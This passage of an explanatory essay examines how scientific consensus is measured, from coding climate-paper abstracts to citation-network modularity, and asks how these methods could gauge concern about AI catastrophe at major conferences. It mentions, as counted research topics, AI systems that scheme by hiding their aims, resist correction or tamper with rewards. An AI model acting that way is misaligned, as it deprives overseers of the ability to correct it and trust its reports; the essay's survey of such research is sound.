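| Explicit or implicit endorsement | All 11,944 | 33% |
| Explicit or implicit endorsement | The 4,014 that endorsed, rejected or were uncertain | 97% |
| Explicit or implicit endorsement | The 3,974 that endorsed or rejected | 98% |
| Anything except rejection | All 11,944 | 99% |

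The arithmetic is right in every row. One group of critics, Legates and colleagues, got an even lower figure of 0.3% by counting only the strictest category and disputing 23 of its 64 abstracts.

These figures measure the positions taken in papers, not the share of climate scientists who think humans are causing warming. The climatologist James Hansen is a prominent believer in human-caused warming, but articles by him fell into four different categories. One on how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide counted as an endorsement, while one about a volcanic eruption took no position.

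### What silence means

Skuce (2017), in *Does it matter if the consensus on anthropogenic global warming is 97%*, describes a test on plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates. Practically all geologists accept it. Skuce and other members of the climate team coded 331 abstracts published in two geology journals in 2015. No abstract stated that the theory is true, 95 (29%) took it for granted, and the other 236 took no position. The 29% is lower than the 33% for climate change, so a low percentage of abstracts endorsing a theory does not necessarily mean that few researchers accept it.

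James Powell would count every paper as agreeing that humans are causing climate change unless it explicitly rejects the claim. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, also lean towards counting silence as acceptance. They argue that researchers who doubted the human cause would be unlikely to keep publishing studies of the effects without raising the question. They coded a random sample of papers published since 2012 and found four rejections among 2,718 abstracts. Only 31% of the abstracts endorsed the claim, but agreement was 99.85% when silent papers were counted as agreeing and 99.53% when they were excluded.

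Skuce objects that Powell's rule is circular because it assumes the near-universal acceptance it is meant to measure. The rule also counts implicit rejections as agreement, which would have included 54 of the 78 rejections that Cook and colleagues found. And some authors don't address the claim because it has nothing to do with their work. For example, a researcher can measure polar ice with radar without having a view on why the ice is melting.

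The plate tectonics test shows that papers can be silent about a claim that nearly everyone accepts, but it doesn't show that silence is a sign of acceptance. Silence is informative only if people who disagreed would probably have said so. Suppose 100 researchers have each written one paper, and 60 of them accept a claim while 40 doubt it. If 30 of those who accept the claim endorse it in their abstracts, but only two of the doubters reject it in theirs, a coder will find 68 silent papers and report 94% agreement among the rest.

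This is the same non-response problem as in surveys, and the same formula applies if *k* is how many times likelier believers are than doubters to state their view. An evenly divided field would produce 97% agreement among climate papers only if *k* were about 33. That is hard to believe, and other evidence counts against it. *Consensus on consensus* (Cook, Oreskes and colleagues, 2016) reports that six studies by its co-authors found 90% to 100% agreement among publishing climate scientists, and an analysis of citation patterns supports the same conclusion.

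### Asking authors to rate their own papers

Cook and colleagues also emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers on the same scale, using the full text. About 1,200 (14%) replied, providing ratings for 2,142 papers. Among papers that took a position, 97.2% endorsed the consensus, nearly the same as the figure from the abstracts. But the share of papers that took no position fell from about two thirds to 35.5%, so endorsements rose to about 63% of all papers rated.

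When authors rated their own papers, they judged that more than half of those whose abstracts took no position did endorse the claim. Many papers therefore seemed neutral in the main study because it covered only their abstracts, which are short. The check can't explain why the rest were neutral, because authors rated what they had written and not what they believed. The response rate was also low, and authors who want their papers to count as endorsements may be more willing to reply.

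The matching 97% figures are weaker confirmation than they look, because two sets of ratings can produce the same overall percentage while disagreeing about most of the individual papers. The economist Tol (2014), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, points out that 63% of the authors' ratings differed from the volunteers' for the same papers. Some difference is expected, because the authors rated whole papers.

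### Tol's criticisms and the reply

Tol also criticized the sample, the raters and the classification. Searching for "climate change" without "global" would have found about four times as many papers, and Tol could not tell which way the narrower search biased the result. Lynas and colleagues later used the wider search and found that the narrower one would have missed most of their skeptical papers. They still found less dissent than Cook and colleagues had, but in more recent papers.

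Twelve volunteers rated an average of 1,922 abstracts each. Tol suspected that they got tired, and found that their average ratings drifted over time. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues answered in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2014) that the drift was almost entirely in how many abstracts the raters judged to take no position, and that the ratio of endorsements to rejections stayed steady.

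The sharpest exchange was over Tol's claim that correcting the raters' errors would lower the consensus to 91%. Tol estimated that 6.7% of the final ratings were still wrong, and assumed that corrections would move abstracts in the same way whatever category they started in. This assumption turned about 300 silent abstracts into rejections, although the raters had found only 78 rejections in total. Cook and colleagues showed that when raters disagreed about a silent abstract, they settled on rejection only 1.8% of the time. With the observed pattern of corrections, the consensus stays within 0.2 points of 97.1%. Cook and colleagues are clearly right, because silent abstracts outnumber rejections by a hundred to one, so even a small error in how many move between the two categories will greatly distort the consensus figure.

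Tol has a stronger argument about which papers should be counted. Most were about the effects of climate change or policies to limit it, and an expert on carbon taxes has no special knowledge of what warms the planet. Among papers that took a position, agreement was about 99% for those on effects and policies, but 93% for those on methods and 94% for those on the climate of the distant past. People who accept that humans are causing climate change are also more likely to study its effects. Tol concludes that the 97% largely reflects the confidence that climate researchers in general have in the specialists who study causes.

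Cook and colleagues did not address this point in their short reply. The point changes whose consensus the study measured, though 93% is still overwhelming. Tol had little doubt that the consensus was real. A later *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) asked how the team had kept raters independent, and added that clear answers would establish the study as the best estimate available.

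### What carries over to AI

Researchers could apply the same five steps to papers on AI, but they would have trouble with the second, defining the claim. Climate coders could start from a published conclusion about past warming, and half of that warming was a natural cut-off. AI catastrophe is a possible future event, and the field has no standard conclusion about it for papers to endorse. Many abstracts contain a phrase such as "advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks", which endorses the claim that catastrophe is possible without indicating whether its probability is at least 10%. A paper that estimated the probability at 1% would endorse the first claim and reject the second.

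Coders would also have to decide how to count a paper's stated motivation. An author may open a paper on training chatbots with a sentence about catastrophe because they believe it, or because their colleagues include one. Other authors fear catastrophe but justify the same method by its immediate uses, which reviewers can check. Counting implicit endorsements worked tolerably for climate papers because a plan to cut emissions makes little sense if emissions don't warm the planet. But making AI systems more reliable is worthwhile whether or not they could ever cause a catastrophe, so a paper on reliability doesn't imply a position on that risk.

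People who doubt the danger of AI seldom write papers about it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that skeptics argue mainly in the popular media, and that their case gets little rigorous treatment in academic literature. Many of the sources in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) are magazine articles, blog posts and talks. A researcher who thinks the concern is silly has little to gain from spending months on a paper against it.

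Suppose that 38% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, as in the survey by Grace and colleagues, and that one in 20 of them writes a paper endorsing that view. Only one in 200 of the others writes a paper rejecting it. If each researcher has written one paper, the three usual calculations give these results:

| How the coder treats silent papers | Apparent agreement |
|---|---|
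| As not endorsing the claim | 2% |
| Leaves them out | 86% |
| As accepting the claim | 99.7% |

None of these is anywhere near 38%.

### What safety papers are about

There seems to be no published study that sorts AI papers by their stance on catastrophic risk. The closest large review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), sorts papers by subject instead. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed references from 11 influential papers, including some that were not peer-reviewed. They kept 383 of about 2,800 candidates, after dropping those that gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow use.

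Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted AI safety papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as image classifiers that fail on corrupted data. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included work on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and a few papers that discuss existential risk directly. They conclude that the breadth of this research challenges the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk.

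The review supports that conclusion for the peer-reviewed literature up to November 1, 2023, when the search closed, but its method made that result somewhat more likely. Searching for "robust" brings in many papers on noisy data. The review also leaves out most preprints and all forum posts, where people worried about extinction often publish, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge.

The categories also separate related work. Many catastrophe scenarios center on AI systems whose goals conflict with human preferences, but papers about such systems are in a different, larger group called "lack of control enforcement". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that ideas such as corrigibility, which is how readily an AI system accepts correction, matter for both present and future systems.

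A paper's subject is poor evidence of its author's opinion. Someone who works on noisy data may put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and a philosopher may write about superintelligence to argue that it is impossible.

### Language models as raters

Language models could make it practical to classify the position taken in every paper at the main AI conferences. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026) tested three models on 6,858 quotations from 210 articles about Bayesian cognitive science, which treats the mind as reasoning with probabilities. The ratings used for comparison came from only one human expert, who rated 251 of the quotations. The models often agreed with one another, but this may be partly because they were trained on similar data, so they can't be treated as independent raters.

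*Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) applied LLMs to research on high-temperature superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. The apparent consensus on how they work varied by material and over time. It also changed when the analysis gave weight to citations and methods, so researchers who automate the analysis still have to decide what to count.

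A model's own estimate of the risk may also bias how it codes ambiguous abstracts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that models give such an estimate when asked. Whether this affects their coding is unknown, but Cook and colleagues worried about the same bias in their volunteers, all of whom accepted human-caused warming.

A good study of AI papers would randomly sample all papers at the main venues, since a search for safety papers selects people who already care about the subject. Raters would record separately whether a paper mentions catastrophe, asserts that it is a real danger, gives a probability or argues against it. The investigators would then ask the authors what position their paper takes and what they believe themselves. Cook and colleagues asked only about the paper's position. Asking about beliefs as well would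 show how often worried and unworried researchers leave their views out of their papers, which is needed to interpret the papers that take no position.

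## Citation and co-authorship networks

Most papers take no position on a contested claim, but nearly all of them cite other papers, and an investigator can learn something from those citations. A high citation count doesn't show that a warning is widely accepted, because a citation may be a criticism, a polite mention in an introduction or an acknowledgment of a borrowed method. Even approving citations may rest on very little evidence.

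### How citations create authority

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the citations behind a medical claim that many specialists believed. The claim was that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with the disease inclusion body myositis. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations between them.

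Four papers with experimental data supported the claim, all from the same laboratory. Six others contained data that weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. They reported no affected muscle fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibers. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these ten.

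The same laboratory wrote two of the six critical papers. It never again cited the data in one of them, though it cited other experimental papers on the subject 104 times.

Greenberg describes several ways in which belief in the claim grew without new evidence. Authors cited review articles that contained no data of their own, which he calls amplification. If one paper cites a second and the second cites a third, the three form a chain. Of the roughly 220,000 chains in the network, 95% ran through four reviews by one research group. Authors also changed the meaning of what they cited. Three papers reported that a study had confirmed the claim, although the study found none of the protein in three of its five patients. A later paper cited as fact the suggestion that the protein "may represent early changes".

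To see how much the neglect of critical papers mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited the equivalent critical evidence. Five of the six critical papers then ranked among the authorities, using a method similar to the one search engines use for web pages. This shows that a claim's citations can greatly overstate the evidence for it, though it doesn't prove that the claim is false. Greenberg judged for himself which citations were supportive, although a colleague checked 17% of the papers.

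*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern in research on removing tumors that have spread to the lungs. In a network of 72 studies, an article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations. A famous warning about AI, or a famous dismissal of one, could have gained its citations in the same way.

### Measuring how divided a literature is

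The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed looking at the pattern of citations instead of the total. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, start from Bruno Latour's idea that an accepted fact becomes a "black box", which researchers use without looking inside. While they are still arguing, their papers should form separate groups that mostly cite their own members. As they come to agree, those divisions should matter less. The method has five steps:

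1. Search a database for papers on the question.
2. Divide the papers into overlapping periods and, within each period, link every paper to those it cites.
3. Use software to sort the papers into groups, so that most links fall inside a group and few run between groups.
4. Calculate the network's modularity, a number that says how strongly it divides into groups, compared with chance.
5. Follow modularity from period to period. If it falls and stays low, the researchers have probably settled the question.

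The formula for modularity is

*Q* = Σ [*L*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)²]

where the sum runs over all the groups, *m* is the number of links in the network, *L* is the number of links inside a group, and *d* is what you get by adding up the links of each of its members. The first term, *L*/*m*, is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second is the share that chance would put there. Each link has two ends, so the network has 2*m* ends, of which the group has *d*. If someone joined the ends at random, a link would have both ends in the group with a probability of about (*d*/2*m*)². A *Q* of zero means that papers link to their own group no more than chance would predict, and a *Q* near 1 means that the groups are almost completely separate.

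Suppose six papers form two triangles of three linked papers each, and a single link joins the triangles. The network has seven links. Each triangle has three links inside it, and its papers' link counts add up to seven, because two papers have two links each and the third has three. Each triangle therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, to *Q*, so *Q* is about 0.36.

If two more links connect the triangles, the network has nine links, each triangle contributes 3/9 − (9/18)², or about 0.08, and *Q* falls to 0.17. The papers in each triangle are as closely linked as before, but a smaller share of the network's links fall within the triangles.

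A single score is hard to interpret because modularity also depends on a network's size. Two unconnected triangles have a *Q* of 0.5, while ten have a *Q* of 0.9. Shwed and Bearman therefore adjust each score using the logarithm of the number of papers.

The software can also find meaningless groups. *Modularity maximization considered harmful* points out that a program searching for the best division of a network will usually find one, even if the links are random. For example, a ring of twelve papers, each linked only to its two neighbors, has no natural camps, but cutting it into three arcs of four gives a *Q* of 0.42, higher than that of the first pair of triangles. The trend over time is therefore more informative than the score in any one period.

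### Spiral, cyclical and flat patterns

Shwed and Bearman tried the method on six questions that researchers had settled and two that people still disputed, according to a grant summary on Grantome. The settled facts included that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. The disputed questions were whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is linked to autism. Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, distinguish three patterns:

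- In a spiral pattern, researchers answer a question and quickly move on to new ones that build on the answer. Climate change research followed this pattern, and its modularity fell and stayed low.
- In a cyclical pattern, they keep returning to old questions without settling them, as they did with smoking in the 1950s.
- In a flat pattern, researchers keep responding to outside critics whose objections are irrelevant to the science. Research on autism and vaccines is the example.

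The flat pattern is a useful warning that a loud public controversy need not reflect a division among researchers.

In the settled cases, the timing of changes in modularity also looks plausible compared with official reports. The Surgeon General's first report on smoking came before modularity had settled at a low level. The 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change came soon after a steep fall, and its 2007 report came long after modularity had settled. But Shwed and Bearman chose these disputes knowing how they had ended. Tests on settled questions can show that modularity falls when researchers agree, but not how often it falls for other reasons.

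*Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* followed two HIV/AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008, linking articles that shared references. Modularity mostly rose, although the field was advancing rapidly. It then dropped sharply in both journals at about the time they began to label articles by discipline. Someone who saw only the modularity scores might have concluded that researchers had suddenly resolved a dispute.

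### Evidence for a court

During a 2013 US Supreme Court hearing on same-sex marriage, Justice Antonin Scalia said that sociologists disagreed considerably about whether being raised by a same-sex couple harms a child. Such disagreement matters to American judges because, when they assess expert testimony, they consider, among other things, whether the relevant scientists widely accept the research.

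adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, used Shwed and Bearman's method to test Scalia's statement, though too late for those two cases. They analyzed 19,430 publications. Modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell steeply over the next ten years and then stayed low, which is the spiral pattern.

Their search had also brought in many irrelevant papers, such as studies of same-sex twins. To check whether these had produced the result, adams and Light started again from the works cited in three legal briefs and a statement in the journal *Pediatrics*, and followed the citations outward for one, two or three steps. The resulting sets had 523, 1,667 and 2,912 publications. Modularity fell in all three, though later in the smaller sets. Since the late 1990s, the scores had been almost the same whichever set they used. This check makes the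 result much more convincing.

A fall in modularity indicates that researchers have come to agree, but not what they agree on, so adams and Light read the most-cited tenth of the papers from four periods. In the period ending in 1985, studies were small and their results mixed. By 1990 researchers were separating the effects of a parent's sexual orientation from those of divorce, and had begun to find no difference between the children. The papers from the periods ending in 2000 and 2010 overwhelmingly reported no difference, and the few exceptions found advantages for children of same-sex parents.

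Greenberg's findings show that reading only much-cited papers is risky. An investigator who did this in the muscle disease literature would have read the four supportive papers and missed the six critical ones. In the parenting case there is some independent support, since adams and Light report that every earlier systematic review had also found no difference. Even two critics of that conclusion, Mark Regnerus and Loren Marks, mainly objected that the studies rarely used representative samples, which challenges whether the consensus is justified rather than whether it exists.

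### Whether a link means agreement

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, object that Shwed and Bearman treat every citation as friendly, although authors also cite papers to attack them. In the example with six papers, suppose all three links between the triangles are rebuttals. Modularity still falls from 0.36 to 0.17 as the second and third appear, so the method indicates growing agreement while the dispute gets worse.

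In the parenting literature, several papers that supported the "no difference" view cited a 2012 article by Regnerus only to debunk it, as did the legal briefs on their side. Each of these citations linked the two sides more closely in the network.

Bruggeman and colleagues extended the formula to count critical citations as negative links, and found that even a small proportion of critical citations changed the groups significantly. They also suspect that the original groups are specialties, not rival camps. For example, researchers who study how smoke damages lung cells may seldom cite those who compare death rates, even if they have no disagreement with them. A fall in modularity might then mean only that two specialties have started to read each other's work.

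Shwed and Bearman reply that their critics have misunderstood what the groups are for. They also reject the proposal to separate friendly citations from hostile ones, because somebody would have to judge each one, and they designed their method to avoid relying on expert judgment. An expert who supports one side may see criticism where an opponent sees a neutral mention.

They are right that coding citations brings back this problem. Volunteers who rated climate abstracts initially disagreed on a third of them, and a citation is often harder to interpret than an abstract. But avoiding judgment doesn't make a measure valid, and their own method still requires judgment to choose the search terms. Shwed (2015) later combined network measures with a reading of the texts in *Robust Science*, a study of research on passive smoking in the 1970s.

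The evidence is mixed on whether a lack of citations indicates disagreement. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* examined the dispute over whether low-fat diets protect people with heart disease. The two sides seemed to disagree because they relied on different evidence rather than because they interpreted the same evidence differently. Research on salt had similarly split into two almost separate bodies of work. In both disputes, gaps in the network reflected disagreement, but the investigators had to look at the papers to find that out.

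Software that reads the text around each citation may offer a compromise. In *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, Lamers and colleagues searched for sentences that cite other work and contain phrases that signal a dispute, such as "controversy" or "in contrast to". Nobody has to judge each citation, and every paper gets the same treatment. They found the least disagreement in mathematics and computer science. This makes the method harder to use on AI, where an author who thinks a rival approach is wrong may publish a better result without mentioning a controversy.

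### Collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics

The largest network study of AI safety research uses co-authorship instead of citations. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, asked how often safety researchers work with researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they selected 6,442 on safety or ethics, using keyword lists and then a language model. They excluded anyone with only one paper in the set and linked those of the remaining 4,564 authors who had written a paper together.

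About 83% of the links stayed within safety or within ethics. Judging by the percentages Roytburg and Miller report for each side, about 51% would have done so if links formed regardless of specialty. The division therefore has a modularity of about 0.33, close to that of a network of two triangles joined by one link.

However, the way the study classifies authors exaggerates the separation. An author's label depends on the keywords in their papers, including the co-authored papers that create the links. If two people write a pure safety paper together, neither can count as a pure ethics author, so a pure safety author can never be linked to a pure ethics author. The 17% of links between the two groups must therefore involve people with mixed records, whom the analysis presumably assigned to one side. Such people are common, since 51% of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both lists.

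Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the two sides depends on very few people. For each pair of safety and ethics authors, they found the shortest route through chains of co-authors, and then counted how many of these routes ran through the best-connected authors. They compared the results with those for the same network after shuffling the safety and ethics labels at random:

| What Roytburg and Miller measured | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
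|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics routes that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Safety–ethics routes that run through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs that five steps or fewer connect | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of *papers*, but the figure in the results is for *authors*. When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled, the top 5% of authors still account for 86.4% of these connections. So almost all of the concentration comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, as in most research networks, rather than from a divide between safety and ethics.

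The five-step result is better evidence of a divide, though a modest one. Five steps connect 23.6% of pairs within safety and 15.0% of pairs within ethics. A typical ethics author can reach a slightly larger share of safety authors than of other ethics authors. At seven steps, the gap between the two sides is no longer statistically significant.

The "safety" group's connection to catastrophic risk is also doubtful. The keywords included "testing", "validation" and "AI robustness". Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, re-sorted 1,882 of the group's papers with a different language model and a narrower definition, which covered research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. Only 27.3% met that definition. Another 31.0% were about the reliability of ordinary models, and 32.1% had no safety, ethics or reliability focus. The two studies agreed on 81.1% of the ethics papers.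 Silva treats the gap as a difference in definitions, not a mistake, but it means that most of the "safety" authors may have no specific interest in catastrophic risk.

Roytburg and Miller's study compares two specialties, safety and ethics, with each other and not with the rest of the field, so even a perfect version of it couldn't show whether concern about catastrophe is mainstream. Their network covers about 6% of the papers they collected. Safety authors might constantly work with people who build language models, but those collaborations would count only if they produced a paper on safety or ethics.

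Separation between two research groups doesn't imply that either rejects the other. Heart surgeons and cancer specialists seldom write papers together, but neither group regards the other as fringe. Roytburg and Miller say that their results measure social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between people who never collaborate.

### What a citation test of AI risk would need

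A better test would be whether researchers outside the specialty use its work. *Bibliometrics for Social Validation* did something similar for new methods of testing chemical safety. It started from 323 papers by a research program at the US Environmental Protection Agency and built a network of about 80,000 publications around them. The original papers had few links to one another, but the wider literature joined them all into one network. This is a weak test of acceptance, since a single citation, even a critical one, is enough to connect a paper.

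*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* comes closer to measuring standing. The study compares 224 climate scientists with 224 contrarians, people who dispute mainstream climate science, and uses about 50,000 other climate researchers as outsiders. The scientists had 17 times the citation authority of the contrarians. The ratio depends on whom the investigators put in each group, and some of the citations were probably dismissals, but these problems are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

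For AI, an investigator would first have to identify papers specifically about catastrophic risk, because a broad search for "safety" mostly finds papers on other topics. They would then have to remove citations by people who work on the subject themselves, because a small community whose members cite one another heavily can accumulate high citation counts without attention from anyone else.

Most researchers mainly cite work on their own problems, so the remaining citations should be compared with the outside citations that other specialties of the same size and age receive. If papers on catastrophic risk make up 2% of a field's output but receive only 0.5% of the citations in everyone else's papers, that suggests neglect only if those other specialties typically receive a larger share.

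The investigator would also have to record why each outside paper cites the work. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, and companies now use it to make chatbots helpful. An engineer who cites that research for the technique may have no opinion about catastrophe. Such citations are good evidence that outside researchers regard safety research as legitimate, but almost no evidence that they endorse its concern about catastrophe. Citations in passages about the danger itself would be more relevant, provided the investigator separated passages that accept the danger from those that reject it or mention it in passing.

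Shwed and Bearman's method would be harder to adapt. It relies on both sides of a dispute publishing papers about it, and people who doubt that AI is dangerous seldom do. If only worried researchers publish on the question, their papers may form one closely linked network with low modularity. The literature would then look settled even if most of the field disagreed with it.

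## Papers, tracks and talks at the main conferences

A concern's standing is easier to see in conference programs than in citation networks. Topic share is the fraction of papers, sessions or talks on a given topic. Unlike a raw count of papers, it doesn't rise just because the field is growing. Reviewers and organizers decide what gets into a program, so a rising topic share is mainly evidence of legitimacy, meaning that researchers can work on the topic and publish the results at the conferences that matter most for their careers.

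### From nine papers to 999

The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset released in 2026, covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its developers had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each paper's title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning risks from the most advanced systems and from AI that pursues the wrong goals
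- Truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- Ethics and fairness
- General capabilities

They then divided the safety papers into 17 subdomains and scored each one on a seven-point scale for how central safety is to it.

| Year | Topic share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
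| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold, but the conferences more than quadrupled in size, so their share of all papers grew 25-fold. Even that figure is unreliable, because it starts from nine papers in 2019, and nine more would have halved it. The rise from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026 is much more reliable because it involves far more papers. Leaving out NeurIPS 2026 probably makes little difference, since the three conferences have had similar shares.

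### What the safety papers are about

| Subdomain | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how a model works inside) | 657 | 1.18% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 0.82% |
| Adversarial robustness (resistance to misleading inputs) | 298 | 0.53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 0.51% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 0.36% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work is hard to check) | 164 | 0.29% |
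| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 0.10% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 0.06% |
| Nine others | 178 | 0.32% |

Most of these subjects appeal to researchers with no interest in catastrophic risk. One researcher may study a model's inner workings to detect deception, another to find out why it misreads X-rays, and a third out of curiosity.

The two subdomains most directly about catastrophe are scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people in charge of it, and tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. Together they have 89 papers, or 0.16% of everything the conferences accepted. Their current share is higher, because both subjects had almost no papers until recent years. But even if all 89 papers were from 2026, they would be only 0.74% of that year's total.

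A broader definition that also includes scalable oversight, monitoring, control, biological risk, forecasting, the theory of goal-directed agents, and experiments on models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave brings the total to 358 papers, or 0.64%. So depending on the definition, roughly one paper in 600 to one in 150 was about the kind of AI behavior that features in catastrophe scenarios.

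The developers wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk directly, but they found that language models judge this poorly and that people sometimes disagree about it. Judging from titles and abstracts alone is even harder, and a paper can discuss a risk without endorsing the concern.

### A broader count of all AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts safety papers across all AI research, including journals, preprints and applied work. ETO defines AI safety research as work to make AI systems, once in use, do what their makers intend with few harmful side effects. The definition covers work on noisy data, explainability and bias, and ETO calls it "broad by design".

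The definition still leaves out some work on catastrophe. An article about how the widespread use of AI might eventually destabilize governments would not count, because the effect is too indirect. Research agendas don't normally count either, and policy papers are less likely to count.

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. Prominent themes included data poisoning, gender bias and algorithmic fairness. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Safety research roughly quadrupled over each period, but its share of AI research was about 2% in both reports because the rest of the field grew too.

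ETO has since added data for 2024, which allows a rough estimate of safety's share of AI research. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles altogether. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety's share would then be a little under 3%.

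The Tracker gives a higher share than ETO (8.3% against 3%), despite its narrower definition, mostly because the two cover different years. For 2019 to 2024, the years that ETO covers, 585 of the Tracker's 31,566 papers are safety papers, or 1.9%. The denominators also differ. ETO's 2 million articles include much applied work, such as software for reading medical scans, that researchers would seldom submit to ICLR.

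### More concern or a wider label

The Tracker's developers also took a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders and searched the safety papers for links to any of them. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 papers they could retrieve had one.

The fall doesn't depend on the nine papers, which are too few to be reliable. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers searched had a link, so the figure for 2019 to 2025 as a whole must have been about a third. The developers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, which is far too few to explain a drop from a third to a sixth.

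They conclude that most of the growth comes from researchers outside the organizations dedicated to safety. That is true of the papers, but it doesn't show that concern has spread to the people who wrote them, because the definition may now cover more ordinary work. The definition was the same for every year, but the field changed. Training on human preferences, for example, became a routine step in building a chatbot, and companies that sell chatbots have commercial reasons to study attacks on their safeguards.

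Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in 2024 that the term "AI safety" had recently expanded beyond existential risk to include problems such as bias. Some people in the field praised the change, while others criticized it.

Both things have probably happened. By ETO's broad definition, the number of safety articles grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India between 2019 and 2024. Growth across all three countries is hard to attribute to a small circle of organizations, but it is little evidence of why researchers chose the subject.

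The Tracker's data could help separate the two explanations. If worry about catastrophe has spread, authors without links to safety organizations should appear in subdomains such as scheming, and on papers with high scores for how central safety is. If everyday work now fits the definition, these authors should be concentrated in alignment training and red-teaming, on papers with lower scores. The developers have published their classifications, so anyone can check. A link to a listed organization is also weak evidence of motive, because the list includes large companies such as Google DeepMind.

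### How classifier errors change the share

Any automatic classifier makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some safety papers and wrongly labels some others as safety. Let *s* be its sensitivity, the proportion of real safety papers that it catches, and *f* its false-positive rate, the proportion of other papers that it mislabels. If the true share is *p*, the observed share is

*o* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

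and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*o* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

When a topic is rare, even a low false-positive rate can badly distort the count. Suppose 200 of 10,000 papers are about safety. A classifier with 80% sensitivity finds 160 of them. If it also mislabels 2% of the other 9,800 as safety papers, it adds 196 false positives. The observed share is then 3.6% instead of 2%, and most of the papers labeled "safety" are about something else.

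The Tracker's classifier can have made this mistake only rarely with 2019 papers. It labeled nine of the 2,701 papers as safety, so even if all nine labels were wrong, the false-positive rate was only about 0.3%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could have been as high as about 0.6%.

The rate may have risen since then. Hardly anyone would mistake a 2019 paper on recognizing cats in photographs for safety research. But ETO found that articles on large language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024, and abstracts about such models often mention harmful answers or human preferences in passing. The table applies the formula to the 8.3% observed in 2026:

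| False-positive rate in 2026 | True share if sensitivity is 80% | True share if sensitivity is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| 2% | 8.1% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 3.7% |

If the classifier misses many papers and rarely mislabels ordinary ones, the true share is higher than the Tracker's figure. If it mislabels one ordinary paper in twenty, the true share is about half the published figure, though still around ten times the 2019 share. For classifier error to explain all the growth, it would have to mislabel about 8% of ordinary papers, more than ten times the highest rate consistent with the 2019 count. The growth is therefore real, but the difference between 6% and 8% doesn't deserve much weight.

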